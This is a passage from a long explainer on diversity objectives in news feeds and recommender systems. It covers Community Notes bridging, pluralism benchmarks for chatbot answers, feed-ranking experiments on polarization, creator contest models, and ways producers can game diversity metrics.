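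In their tests, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used the pool of available articles as the reference for viewpoints. If an outlet publishes only one side of an argument, a recommender that shows only that side has a distance of zero from the pool. A reference from outside the outlet, such as an opinion survey, would reveal the missing side.

Some later work on news recommenders applies the idea directly. *D-RDW* (2025) tests a recommender on a public news-reading dataset and ranks algorithms by how close they come to chosen target values rather than by how high their diversity scores are.

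### Ranking by agreement between opponents

*Bridging-based ranking* uses people's reactions instead of labels. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), it usually ranks items by how much groups that would normally disagree both approve of them.

The best-known example is Community Notes, which X launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and they rate one another's notes. X shows a note to the public only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the model that predicts how rater $u$ will judge note $n$:

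$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\,f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. The system judges the note by $i_n$, its helpfulness after the model has accounted for viewpoint.

In this example, 90 raters lean one way ($f_u=1$) and 10 lean the other ($f_u=-1$). A helpful vote counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as −1. The example omits $\mu$ and $i_u$.

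| | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | Total | $f_n$ | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 81 | 1 | 82 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Note B | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0 | 0.6 |

A simple vote ranks A first. The bridging model attributes all of A's support to viewpoint, so it ranks B first even though one camp is nine times as large as the other.

X's actual test is stricter. When fitting the model, X penalizes large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as large values of $f_n$, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The model therefore attributes votes to viewpoint where it can. X labels a note "helpful" only if $i_n$ reaches 0.40.

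The system learns whatever difference between people best explains how they vote on notes, without being told who is liberal or conservative (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024). The original paper, *Birdwatch* (2022), checked the results with a survey and found that bridging selected notes that people of different political affiliations considered helpful, and did so better than a method without bridging.

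The scale has only one dimension, which X originally justified by the risk of reading too much into limited data. That reason is weaker now that there is more data. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used 34.6 million ratings from about 406,000 people, and its own version of the model had 200 dimensions. Using one dimension is a limitation because some disagreements don't follow the main political divide. If supporters and opponents of labour unions were spread evenly along X's scale, the model could not detect their disagreement, and a note that only the larger group liked could be treated as having support from both sides.

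### Common ground is not the same as diversity

Bridging can reduce the range of views that people see. For example, one column might argue for more immigration, another for less, and a third for faster decisions on applications, which both camps support. A bridging system would put the third column first. A deliberative recommender would make sure that readers also saw the other two. If a feed ranked everything by agreement, columnists would also have a reason to avoid any position that one camp rejects.

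*Bridging Systems* (2023) lists "exposure diversity", or showing people sources they don't normally see, as a separate way to improve relations between groups. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* questions whether agreement should be the aim. It criticizes research on news recommenders for relying on liberal and deliberative theories about how people can resolve disagreements rationally. It argues for adding *agonism*, the view that political conflict is a lasting and legitimate part of democracy.

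Bridging suits Community Notes better than it suits opinion writing, because a note has to be acceptable to a mixed audience to work. But an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear.

### What a fair AI answer would contain

A news feed can spread viewpoints over many articles, but a chatbot often gives one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose 60% of a country favours compulsory voting, 40% opposes it, and 100 people ask a chatbot about it.

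- An **Overton-pluralistic** model gives every person all the reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model matches the population. About 60 people get an answer in favour and 40 get one against.
- A **steerable** model takes whichever perspective a user requests.

Only the first approach guarantees that each person sees more than one view. The second produces variety across the population, but someone who asks once may hear only one side. Sorensen and colleagues also note that the second approach would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a chatbot with users everywhere has no obvious population to match. Steering requires deciding which perspectives to allow, and can reduce a group to a stereotype.

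According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's published rules for its models combine an objective point of view by default with perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

#### How many views do answers cover?

Counting distinct claims in chatbot answers measures how varied the answers are, but not whether people find their own opinion in them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions about values. For each of three questions, a participant wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the group that held it rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

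$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{viewpoints the answer covers}}{\text{all viewpoints found for that question}}$$

They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it raises this to 0.66.

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the score would have been 0.69. Different models therefore leave out different viewpoints, but someone who uses only one chatbot doesn't benefit from that.

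The weighted scores look worse, averaging 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, so models often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes the threshold of 4 harder to reach.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of claims people make in open discussions. Models covered fewer views once users revealed their own beliefs. A chatbot that does this would tend to leave out opposing arguments when answering people who had not considered them.

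#### Can both sides approve of the same answer?

A complete answer may still annoy everyone. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an answer by the approval it gets from each side. The method first excludes any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one whose approval from the two sides is closest to equal.

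They tested this with 7,434 Americans, 20 disputed issues and 1,600 answers. The prompts came from real Reddit posts, many of them angry or slanted. Participants gave their position and then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. A score of 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval, and 0.75 means people agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
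|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The answer with a paragraph for each side was the most neutral on 60% of issues. On average, people approved of it only slightly less than an answer that agreed with them, which suggests that a balanced chatbot could keep partisan users. But the drop was larger in some cases, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side.

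Grok's default answers were about equally popular with both sides, but on 95% of issues another answer was more popular with one side and no less popular with the other. Equal approval is therefore a poor goal by itself, since an answer that everyone dislikes also achieves it.

This result narrows the gap between bridging and preserving disagreement, because the answer both sides liked presented their disagreement openly. But two paragraphs can't represent six positions on gun control, so an answer can get high approval despite poor coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher coverage had tended to seem *more* politically slanted in an earlier study. With only seven models, the link may be due to chance.

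#### Matching a population or a perspective

Models are worse at reproducing how opinions are distributed. *SimBench* (2025) scored 45 models on a scale where 100 means matching people's answers perfectly and 0 means doing no better than giving every option equal probability. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Later methods have improved on similar tasks. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) generates imagined people and their perspectives before estimating the spread of opinion. It came 8% to 26% closer to the real distributions than an earlier method, without using any survey answers for training.

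Steering has limits too. Earlier studies cited in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that telling a model to answer as a member of a group brings its opinions closer to that group's but does not remove the difference. *POW* (2025), an audit of models' political range, found that most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine free markets with social liberalism. Refusing to argue for authoritarian positions may be deliberate, but the other combination is an ordinary political view, so its absence is harder to defend. The range did widen with each generation of Meta's Llama models from version 2 to version 4.

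Training may be part of the cause. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that the usual way of collecting people's preferences between answers cannot teach a model certain preferences.

### Does more varied exposure change people?

During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to reduce how much some Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. They reported in 2023 that the change had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or restored chronological feeds also found no effect on polarization. These results count against the simple idea that people dislike their political opponents because an algorithm hides opposing views.

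More recent trials have changed *what* replaces the usual posts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension rearranged their feeds. A control group kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives:

| Feed | What changed |
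|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning moved up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, and insults and outrage moved down |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Political posts gave way to ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations |
| Diverse Approval | Political posts gave way to ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value |
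| Add News | Articles from 95 credible and politically varied outlets made up as much as 15% of the feed |

People rated their feelings toward both parties on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all five feeds, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop is equal to two and a half years of growth. The effect was significant individually for Add News and for the feed that also moved toxic posts down, but not for Diverse Approval.

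**Knowledge.** No feed had a significant effect on how much people knew about the news, including the one that added news articles.

People reported slightly worse experiences, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

The effect on polarization is small and only moderately certain. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and even if no feed had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. But all five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, and two other experiments found similar effects. Levy (2021) asked people to follow news outlets from the other side and reduced polarization by about 1 point. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down on X for ten days and reduced it by 2.1 points.

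None of these results isolates the effect of diversity. Add News gave people more varied outlets, but it also gave them more news, more reliable news and fewer of their usual posts, and any of these changes could explain the results. A cleaner test would add the same amount of equally reliable news to two feeds, using many outlets in one and a few like-minded outlets in the other.

The trial may also understate what a platform could achieve, because the trial did not cover phones and gave writers and politicians no reason to change what they post.

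### The problem of false balance

Giving two views equal space misleads readers if the evidence for them is unequal. A feed that paired every article on climate science with one denying that the climate is changing would score well if the target were equal space. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly defined range of "reasonable" answers could have the same effect.

One reply is to balance values but not facts. In the neutrality study, Stray and colleagues asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether climate change is occurring. This avoids the clearest cases of false balance, although many political arguments mix facts and values. Some people may also still object, as one participant did to a balanced answer about school vouchers, writing "There are not two sides of this coin". But participants strongly disliked balanced answers less often than default ones (4% of ratings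 compared with 7%).

Another reply is to give each view space in proportion to its support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, defines a neutral article partly as one that presents significant viewpoints proportionally and avoids exaggerating fringe ones. The result depends on whose support is counted. If 30% of the public believes something that nearly all the evidence contradicts, weighting by popularity gives the claim 30% of the space, while weighting by expert opinion gives it almost none. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' weighted score counts people, so it protects against fringe views but not against popular mistakes.

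A chatbot could also show how much support each view has, so that it can mention a minority position without suggesting that experts are evenly split. Sorensen and colleagues favoured this approach but warned that models in 2024 were bad at expressing certainty.

Tests can also discourage padding an answer with invented views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends pairing coverage with *validity*, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people actually support or find defensible. If an answer offers four views and only two of them are among the six that people hold, its coverage is 0.33 and its validity is 0.5. Inventing more views to raise coverage risks lowering validity. The survey adds that the list of six itself depends on who proposed the views and judged them defensible.

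A system with a *quality floor* admits only sources that meet some standard, then diversifies among them. Add News worked this way, choosing its 95 outlets by outside ratings of their reliability and political leaning. The floor keeps out sites that publish fabricated stories, which a system optimizing only for diversity would promote for being different. It can also keep out honest local papers and new publishers that no one has rated yet.

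## How can a diversity objective fail when nobody is cheating?

A minimum quality standard that shuts out new publishers reduces the variety it was meant to protect, even if everyone is honest. EcoAgent failed in a similar way in one simulation, where producers' total satisfaction rose but fewer producers stayed. Other failures come from how creators respond to a diversity rule, or from a measure that doesn't count what they stop making.

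### When tastes and content move together

Most methods for diversifying a feed treat users' tastes and creators' styles as fixed. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let both change. They represent each user's taste $u_j$ and each creator's style $v_i$ as an arrow of length 1. Arrows that point the same way are a perfect match, arrows at right angles are unrelated, and opposite arrows mean complete dislike. Each round has three steps:

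1. The system recommends one creator to each user, with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,u_j\cdot v_i}$. A higher $\beta$ favours close matches more strongly.
2. The user's taste turns towards a creator they like and away from one they dislike: $u_j\leftarrow N\big(u_j+\eta_u f(v_i,u_j)\,v_i\big)$.
3. The creator's style turns towards users in that round's audience who liked the content and away from those who didn't: $v_i\leftarrow N\big(v_i+\frac{\eta_c}{|J_i|}\sum_{j\in J_i}\text{sign}(u_j\cdot v_i)\,u_j\big)$.

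Here $N$ rescales an arrow to length 1, $J_i$ is the creator's audience, and $\eta_u$ and $\eta_c$ set how fast users and creators change. The function $f$ is positive for content the user likes and negative for content they dislike.

Suppose $\eta_u=0.1$ and $f$ is the match $u_j\cdot v_i$. A creator whose style is 60° from a user's taste pulls that taste about 2.4° closer, while one at 120° pushes it about 2.4° further away. If the same creator keeps appearing, the user's taste ends up either aligned with the creator's style or directly opposed to it.

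Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has at least some fixed chance of reaching every user, the system almost always ends in one tight cluster or two opposite ones, however many dimensions taste has. The proof assumes that $\eta_u<\tfrac12$ and $\eta_c\le\tfrac12\eta_uL_f$, where $L_f$ is the smallest absolute value $f$ can take when a user likes or dislikes something. The proof therefore requires creators to adapt more slowly than users, although the simulations polarized even without this condition.

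In the proof, no recommendation can break up the clusters once they have formed, and some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such clusters from almost any starting point. Since every recommendation has a positive probability, that sequence will happen eventually.

The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long "eventually" is, and it could be very long. With 50 creators and $\beta=1$, the guaranteed minimum chance of any one recommendation is only about 0.0027, so the guaranteed minimum chance of one particular set of recommendations to 100 users is about $10^{-257}$. In simulations with 50 creators, 100 users and ten dimensions of taste, the system polarized much faster, within 1,000 rounds.

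A platform that adds random recommendations to help lesser-known creators satisfies the theorem's main condition, but so does one that uses the ordinary rule in step 1. The theorem therefore shows that random exposure can't prevent polarization in this model, but not that it causes polarization. In the simulations, though, less selective recommendations made the system polarize faster. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overlapping audiences, which pull creators in similar directions.

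#### Fewer choices for each user, more variety overall

A system can avoid this outcome by showing each user only the $k$ closest creators. Lin and colleagues prove that, with $n$ creators, states with $n/k$ clusters (rounded down) can then last forever. With $k=5$, for example, 50 creators can stay in ten clusters of five. Users see only the five creators in their own cluster, so nothing pulls the clusters together.

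They don't prove that the system will reach such a state, but their simulations suggest that a small $k$ helps. These are the results after 1,000 rounds with $\beta=1$:

| Creators available to each user ($k$) | Average distance between creators | Variety in one user's recommendations | Tendency to polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no limit) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
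| 10 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The last column is 1 when all creators are in one cluster or two opposite ones. Random styles in ten dimensions would score about 0.25.

At $k=5$ the platform keeps much of its variety, but each user's five creators are nearly identical to one another. That might be acceptable for music, but for news it would fail Helberger's deliberative theory, which requires people to encounter opposing arguments. With no limit, about 12% of a user's recommendations still come from the opposite cluster, which explains the 0.42.

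At $\beta=1$, filtering out only the content that users would dislike reduced the average distance between creators to 0.13, leaving nearly everyone in one cluster. This was probably because the filter removed dislike, the only force pushing creators apart. Showing users only creators within 45° of their taste raised the distance to 1.38.

#### How much the result depends on the model

No one joins or leaves in this model, so no newcomer can fill a gap between clusters. Content varies in style but not in quality, and every part of a user's taste can change. The system stayed more diverse when Lin and colleagues kept part of each user's profile fixed, and they suggest that partly fixed tastes may explain why real platforms are less polarized than the theorem predicts. They also note that the theorem may not apply if a creator's guaranteed exposure ends after a trial period. The theorem is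 therefore a stronger warning about permanent guarantees than about temporary help for newcomers.

Other models give results more favourable to diversity. In one by De Pasquale and colleagues, personalized recommendations push each user's opinion to one extreme or the other, but occasional contrasting content keeps opinions moving around intermediate values. Only users adapt in that model, and the added diversity lowers engagement. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) lets creators adapt too and includes the influence of users' social networks. It finds that balancing diversity with personalization counteracts clustering. Which result holds seems to depend on what else influences people's tastes, and none of these models can settle that question. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) notes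 that models like Lin and colleagues' change opinions by formula and leave out what people say to one another.

A platform could check for this problem by clustering creators by the content they make and counting the clusters every few months. To learn whether random exposure was responsible, it would need separate groups, each with its own users and creators and a different amount of random exposure, like the closed splits at Google and Instagram.

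### Guaranteed exposure and the reward for effort

Producers have less reason to do good work if they will get an audience regardless. Economists study this with contest models. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026), each producer chooses a quality $q$, which costs $q^\beta$ to make. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the polarization model.) The system ranks the items by quality and shows the item in place $k$ with probability $p_k$. A producer earns 1 when the system shows their item.

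The table gives the results for three equally able producers with $\beta=2$, calculated from the model.

| Chance of exposure for first, second and third place | Average quality produced | Average quality users see |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If all producers get equal exposure, effort doesn't bring them any more of it, so none of them make an effort. Guaranteeing each producer 10% of the exposure lowers the quality users see by a quarter compared with a winner-takes-all system.

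But a more even split is not always worse. The 50/50/0 split gives better quality than 80/10/10 by both measures, although it spreads exposure more evenly (an HHI of 0.50 compared with 0.66). Effort weakens here when a producer receives exposure even for the worst item.

Golrezaei and colleagues prove that winner-takes-all always gives users the best quality in this model. If the platform cares about the average quality of everything on it, and costs rise faster than quality ($\beta>1$), the best rule gives equal shares to everyone except the producer in last place. A platform that cares about both should give nothing to the producer in last place, equal shares to those in the middle, and possibly more to the one in first place.

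The choice matters more in a large market. With 100 producers and $\beta=2$, winner-takes-all gives an average quality of 0.02, but the items users see average 0.67. Giving equal shares to every producer except the last yields about 0.10 on both measures.

#### Barriers to newcomers

*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) uses a similar contest to show that a barrier to entry can arise even when no rule keeps newcomers out. Suppose two established creators compete for a single prize of 1. In equilibrium, a creator's chance of beating the other equals what they spend on quality, so spending 0.5 gives a 50% chance. A newcomer with the same costs would have to beat both, which happens 25% of the time, so they would spend 0.5 to win 0.25 on average.

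The general result requires that all creators have the same costs, that perfect quality costs more than the total reward, and that a new entrant doesn't increase the reward for any place. It also assumes that established creators don't change their strategy. The barrier can disappear if everyone except the last creator gets a share, because a new entrant then creates another paid place.

Zhu and colleagues see a benefit in such barriers. If a fixed reward of 1 attracts 100 creators, they can spend only 0.01 each on average, and if quality $q$ costs $q^2$ to produce, their average quality can't exceed 0.1. The argument is weaker when users mainly see the best items, because a low average then does little harm.

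They also propose charging every creator an entry fee and returning the money as prizes. In an example with three creators, the original prizes are ½, ½ and 0. With a fee of ½, the platform can pay 1½, ½ and ½, so the winner is 1 ahead after the fee and the others break even. If an item's cost equals its quality, the expected quality of the *best* item rises from 0.45 to 0.60. Average quality stays at one third, so the gain comes entirely from making the rewards less equal.

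The fee drives nobody out in that example, but it can when creators instead earn in proportion to their quality. Zhu and colleagues simulated 30 creators with different costs and found that higher fees always reduced the total quality produced. A small fee improved measures that gave more weight to the best items, but a large fee drove out so many creators that those measures got worse too.

#### Quality and variety

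These contests rank everyone on a single scale, so they have no place for a specialist whom a few people love and most ignore. *Quality-Variety Tradeoffs in Recommendation Systems on Content Platforms* (Zou, Wu and Sarvary, 2025) models creators who decide whether to enter and how good to make their content, for consumers with different tastes. Putting more weight on quality can reduce the variety of content and the number of unexpected hits, and may make the platform less valuable to consumers overall. The effect depends partly on how much consumers' tastes differ, how easily creators can change the type of content they make, and how hard it is to enter.

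In this model, the variety that people consume first falls as the platform puts more weight on quality, then rises as the weight increases further. A test of a small change could therefore give the wrong idea of what a larger one would do.

*When More is Less* (Skiti, Luo and Lin, 2022) found signs of a similar trade-off in data from a sharing-economy platform. Established sellers changed their strategies to get a better place in the display, and this competition discouraged others from entering.

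#### Keeping the incentive

Platforms can help newcomers without guaranteeing them an audience forever. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a trial period with a fixed number of views, after which only creators who pass a test go on to get more. In simplified form, a creator of quality $\mu$ can expect

$$\text{exposure}=q+P(\mu)\,H$$

where $q$ is now the number of guaranteed views, $P(\mu)$ is the chance of passing and $H$ is the exposure that follows.

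Suppose a newcomer gets 1,000 views during the trial and 50,000 more after passing. If better work raises the chance of passing from 10% to 20%, expected exposure rises from 6,000 to 11,000 views. A flat guarantee of 6,000 views would give the weaker creator the same exposure but no reason to improve. Google's exploration test used a similar principle, since videos eventually lost their reserved places.

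In Chen and colleagues' model of an advertising-funded platform, the most profitable algorithm drops the least able creators, shows moderately able ones only to interested viewers, and shows the most able to everyone. If advertising brings in enough money, the platform can pay creators instead of showing their work to people who don't want it.

A platform could check whether a guarantee lowers quality by randomly assigning producers guarantees of different sizes, then comparing how often people finish or return to their work. The two-week test by Hu and colleagues found no detectable fall in likes or comments per view for boosted creators, but a temporary boost is unlikely to change creators' effort as much as a permanent guarantee.

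### When the measure improves and diversity doesn't

A platform that reports only the average variety within each user's feed can miss a loss of variety across all users. *Social Physics* (2026) presents this "diversity paradox" as a general effect of recommender systems, although the Spotify podcast experiment found the reverse. A platform can check for it by calculating the effective number of producers in everyone's pooled consumption and reporting that beside the figure for individual users.

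#### Counting names instead of differences

Even the pooled figure can be misleading if producers become alike. Suppose 50 creators have equal exposure, but their styles have merged into a few clusters. The next table compares three measures. Its last column is $1/(1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is Rao–Stirling diversity, computed with similarity 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters.

| Styles of the 50 creators | Effective number of producers | Average distance between creators | Effective number of styles |
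|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Two opposite clusters | 50 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Three unrelated clusters | 50 | 0.96 | 3 |
| Ten unrelated clusters | 50 | 1.30 | 10 |

The effective number of producers stays at 50 throughout, so an audit based on names would find nothing wrong.

Average distance reflects the difference but ranks two opposite clusters above three unrelated ones, because opposite styles are further apart (2) than unrelated ones (1.41). For example, in an experiment by Lin and colleagues that started from real film ratings, giving more weight to diverse recommendations raised the average distance between creators while the system became more polarized. The researchers suggest that the average rose because the two clusters had become more equal in size.

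A better check is to count clusters as well as names and have people read or watch a sample from each cluster to see whether the differences matter.

#### Choosing one measure, or stopping too early

Long simulations that track several measures show how easily a single measure can mislead. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) ran eight personalized algorithms for 50 rounds on four sets of film, music and product ratings. In each round, every user chose one item at random from a list of 30, and the system retrained on the results.

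Almost all the algorithms made recommendations more concentrated over time. iALS, one of the most accurate, recommended few blockbusters on the large film dataset, so it scored well on the average popularity of its recommendations, but it almost never recommended the least popular items. RP³β at first increased diversity on the product ratings and Amazon music datasets, then reduced it, so a test that ended after a few rounds would have shown an improvement.

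They also tested two re-ranking methods, one that promotes less popular items and one that matches the mix of popular and unpopular items to each user's history. On the large film dataset, the benefits lasted for all 50 rounds, but only when the correction had a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the product ratings, which had less data per item, the effect was often small. The simulation had a fixed catalogue and users who never left, so it can't show whether these methods would help new producers or drive users away.

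#### Protecting an old list

A list of producers to protect becomes outdated as soon as producers join, grow or close. Suppose a platform lists 300 small producers and reserves 30% of exposure for them. Three years later, 100 have closed, 50 have become large and 400 new small producers have joined. The 200 survivors still get 30%, so the platform reports that it has met its target. If the newcomers together get 4%, they average 0.01% each, compared with 0.15% for the producers on the list. A Gini coefficient calculated only for the original producers would miss the newcomers too.

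Platforms can check for this by reporting how much exposure goes to producers who joined in the past year and how many of them are still active a year later. They should also track how many producers leave each year, since the total can stay steady despite heavy turnover.

#### Users who leave

Measures based on shares ignore the size of the audience, so a platform's HHI can improve while its users leave for another platform. Suppose platform A has 80% of all viewing, spread evenly over 100 producers, and platform B has the other 20%, spread evenly over ten different ones. The effective number of producers across both platforms is about 96. Platform A then spreads its viewing evenly over 120 producers, but its share falls to 60% because some users prefer B. A's effective number rises from 100 to 120, but the combined number falls to about 53.

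Average individual diversity can also rise because users leave. If half of A's users watch two genres each and the other half watch ten, the average is six. If half of the two-genre users leave, the average rises to about 7.3, though nobody who stayed has changed what they watch.

To detect this, a platform needs to follow everyone who was using it when the policy began, including those who later leave, and report total viewing hours as well as shares. It can't see what people watch elsewhere, but independent panels that record browsing across many sites, like the one Shi and colleagues used to compare ChatGPT with Google, could show whether the variety moved to another platform or disappeared.

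## How can producers and platforms game a diversity objective?

A diversity measure can also improve because a producer or platform has changed what it counts. In the market where five producers have 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of attention, the largest could divide its work among three accounts with 20% each. It would still get 60% of the attention, but the HHI would fall from 0.415 to 0.175, the effective number would rise from 2.4 to 5.7, and the Gini coefficient would improve from 0.50 to 0.24.

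Dividing a share $p$ equally among $k$ accounts lowers the HHI by

$$p^2\left(1-\frac1k\right)$$

Splitting into three accounts changes the measure by 0.24 for the largest producer but by less than 0.002 for one with a 5% share. The producer that a diversity rule is most likely to restrain can therefore distort the measure most. Some companies, such as newspaper groups, run several brands for ordinary reasons, but the effect on the measure is the same.

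Producers can also use extra accounts to get around rules against repetition. X's author-diversity step, for example, lowers the scores of repeat posts from one account, but it would not lower the scores of three posts from three accounts.

### Which exposure rules reward copies?

The reward for copying depends on whether a rule counts items or producers. In the earlier comparison of exposure targets, producer A had six two-star items, B had three three-star items and C had one four-star item. Suppose C adds an exact copy of its item, either under its own name or a new one.

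| Exposure rule | C's share before | With a copy under the same name | With a copy under a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every producer | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| In proportion to number of items | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| In proportion to total quality | 16% | 28% | 28% |
| At least 8% for every producer | 8% | 8% | 16% |

Rules that count producers are hard to game with copied items, but they reward producers who create false identities. Copying works when a rule adds up items or their ratings, whatever name the copies are posted under. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two producers have two items each and every item gets equal exposure. If one producer adds a copy of one of its items, its share of exposure rises from 50% to 60%.

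An ordinary ranking can reward copies too, because a copy takes a second place in the list. To find out whether fairness rules increase this reward, Di Nunzio, Fabris and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives for Item Duplication under Fair Ranking Policies*, simulated five items competing over 100 repetitions of one search. A ranking based only on relevance used the same order every time. The fairness-aware ranking rotated the items to bring each one's share of attention closer to its share of relevance:

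$$\frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}\approx\frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}$$

where $A_i$ is the total attention item $i$ receives and $R_i$ is its total relevance.

Suppose the five items have relevance 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and each gets attention exactly in proportion to its relevance. The best item gets 22% of the attention. Adding an equally relevant copy raises its owner's share to 36%, and adding a copy with half the relevance raises it to 30%. Under the relevance-only ranking, the fifth item got less than a thousandth of the first item's attention, so a copy of the fifth would have gained almost no attention.

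In the simulation, copies gained more under the fairness-aware ranking for all five items, at every difference in relevance, and whether or not copying reduced the copy's relevance. The gain was smaller when copying reduced relevance or when the ranking put less weight on fairness. The simulation did not include duplicate detection, which many real marketplaces have.

Di Nunzio and colleagues suggest working out who benefits from an item's exposure and including that in the fairness rule. This is fairly easy for a shop with one seller per listing, but harder for a web page, where the writer, the publisher and the person the page is about may all benefit.

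### False newcomers and false independence

Support for new producers gives established ones a reason to pose as new. Suppose a platform offers each new account 1,000 trial views. A company that opens 100 accounts collects 100,000 views even if every account fails the trial. A permanent guarantee of views would be worth more, since the company would keep collecting them for as long as the accounts existed.

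False accounts reduce the traffic that real newcomers receive. If the platform reserves a fixed amount of traffic for new accounts and half of those accounts are false, each real newcomer gets half as much as it would without them. Testing also takes longer. Under the pairwise method of Jaoua and colleagues, adding 100 false creators to 100 real ones would roughly quadruple the number of comparisons.

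A related problem in news and product reviews is that outlets can look independent but publish for the same client. AI search makes such coverage more valuable. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search engines strongly favour "earned" media, such as third-party reviews and articles, over companies' own sites. If one company pays for articles on ten sites, an engine can cite ten sources that all express that company's view.

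### Mass-produced AI content

Volume alone can overwhelm a rule that rewards each upload, even if nobody hides who made the content. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform had given creators in its Local Life channel an AI video-making tool. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used it, and AI videos made up about 30% of uploads.

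The researchers compared 2,497 creators who used the tool with similar creators who didn't. Over two months, the AI users typically posted about four more videos and received about the same total engagement. Viewers liked the individual videos less. They watched AI videos past a minimum length 7.6 percentage points less often than comparable human-made ones, and finished them 2.7 points less often.

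The recommender limited the effect. A typical AI video appeared in feeds 59 fewer times in its first 31 days than a similar human-made video, and when the supply of AI videos rose, the exposure of new ones tended to fall afterwards. Engagement per view changed little as supply grew. Ranking by engagement therefore gave viewers some protection from the influx of AI videos. A rule that gave every upload equal exposure would have removed this protection and given AI videos about 30% of the channel's exposure.

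The daily data can't prove that growing supply caused the drop in exposure. Four of the ten researchers work at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company.

#### Music and fake plays
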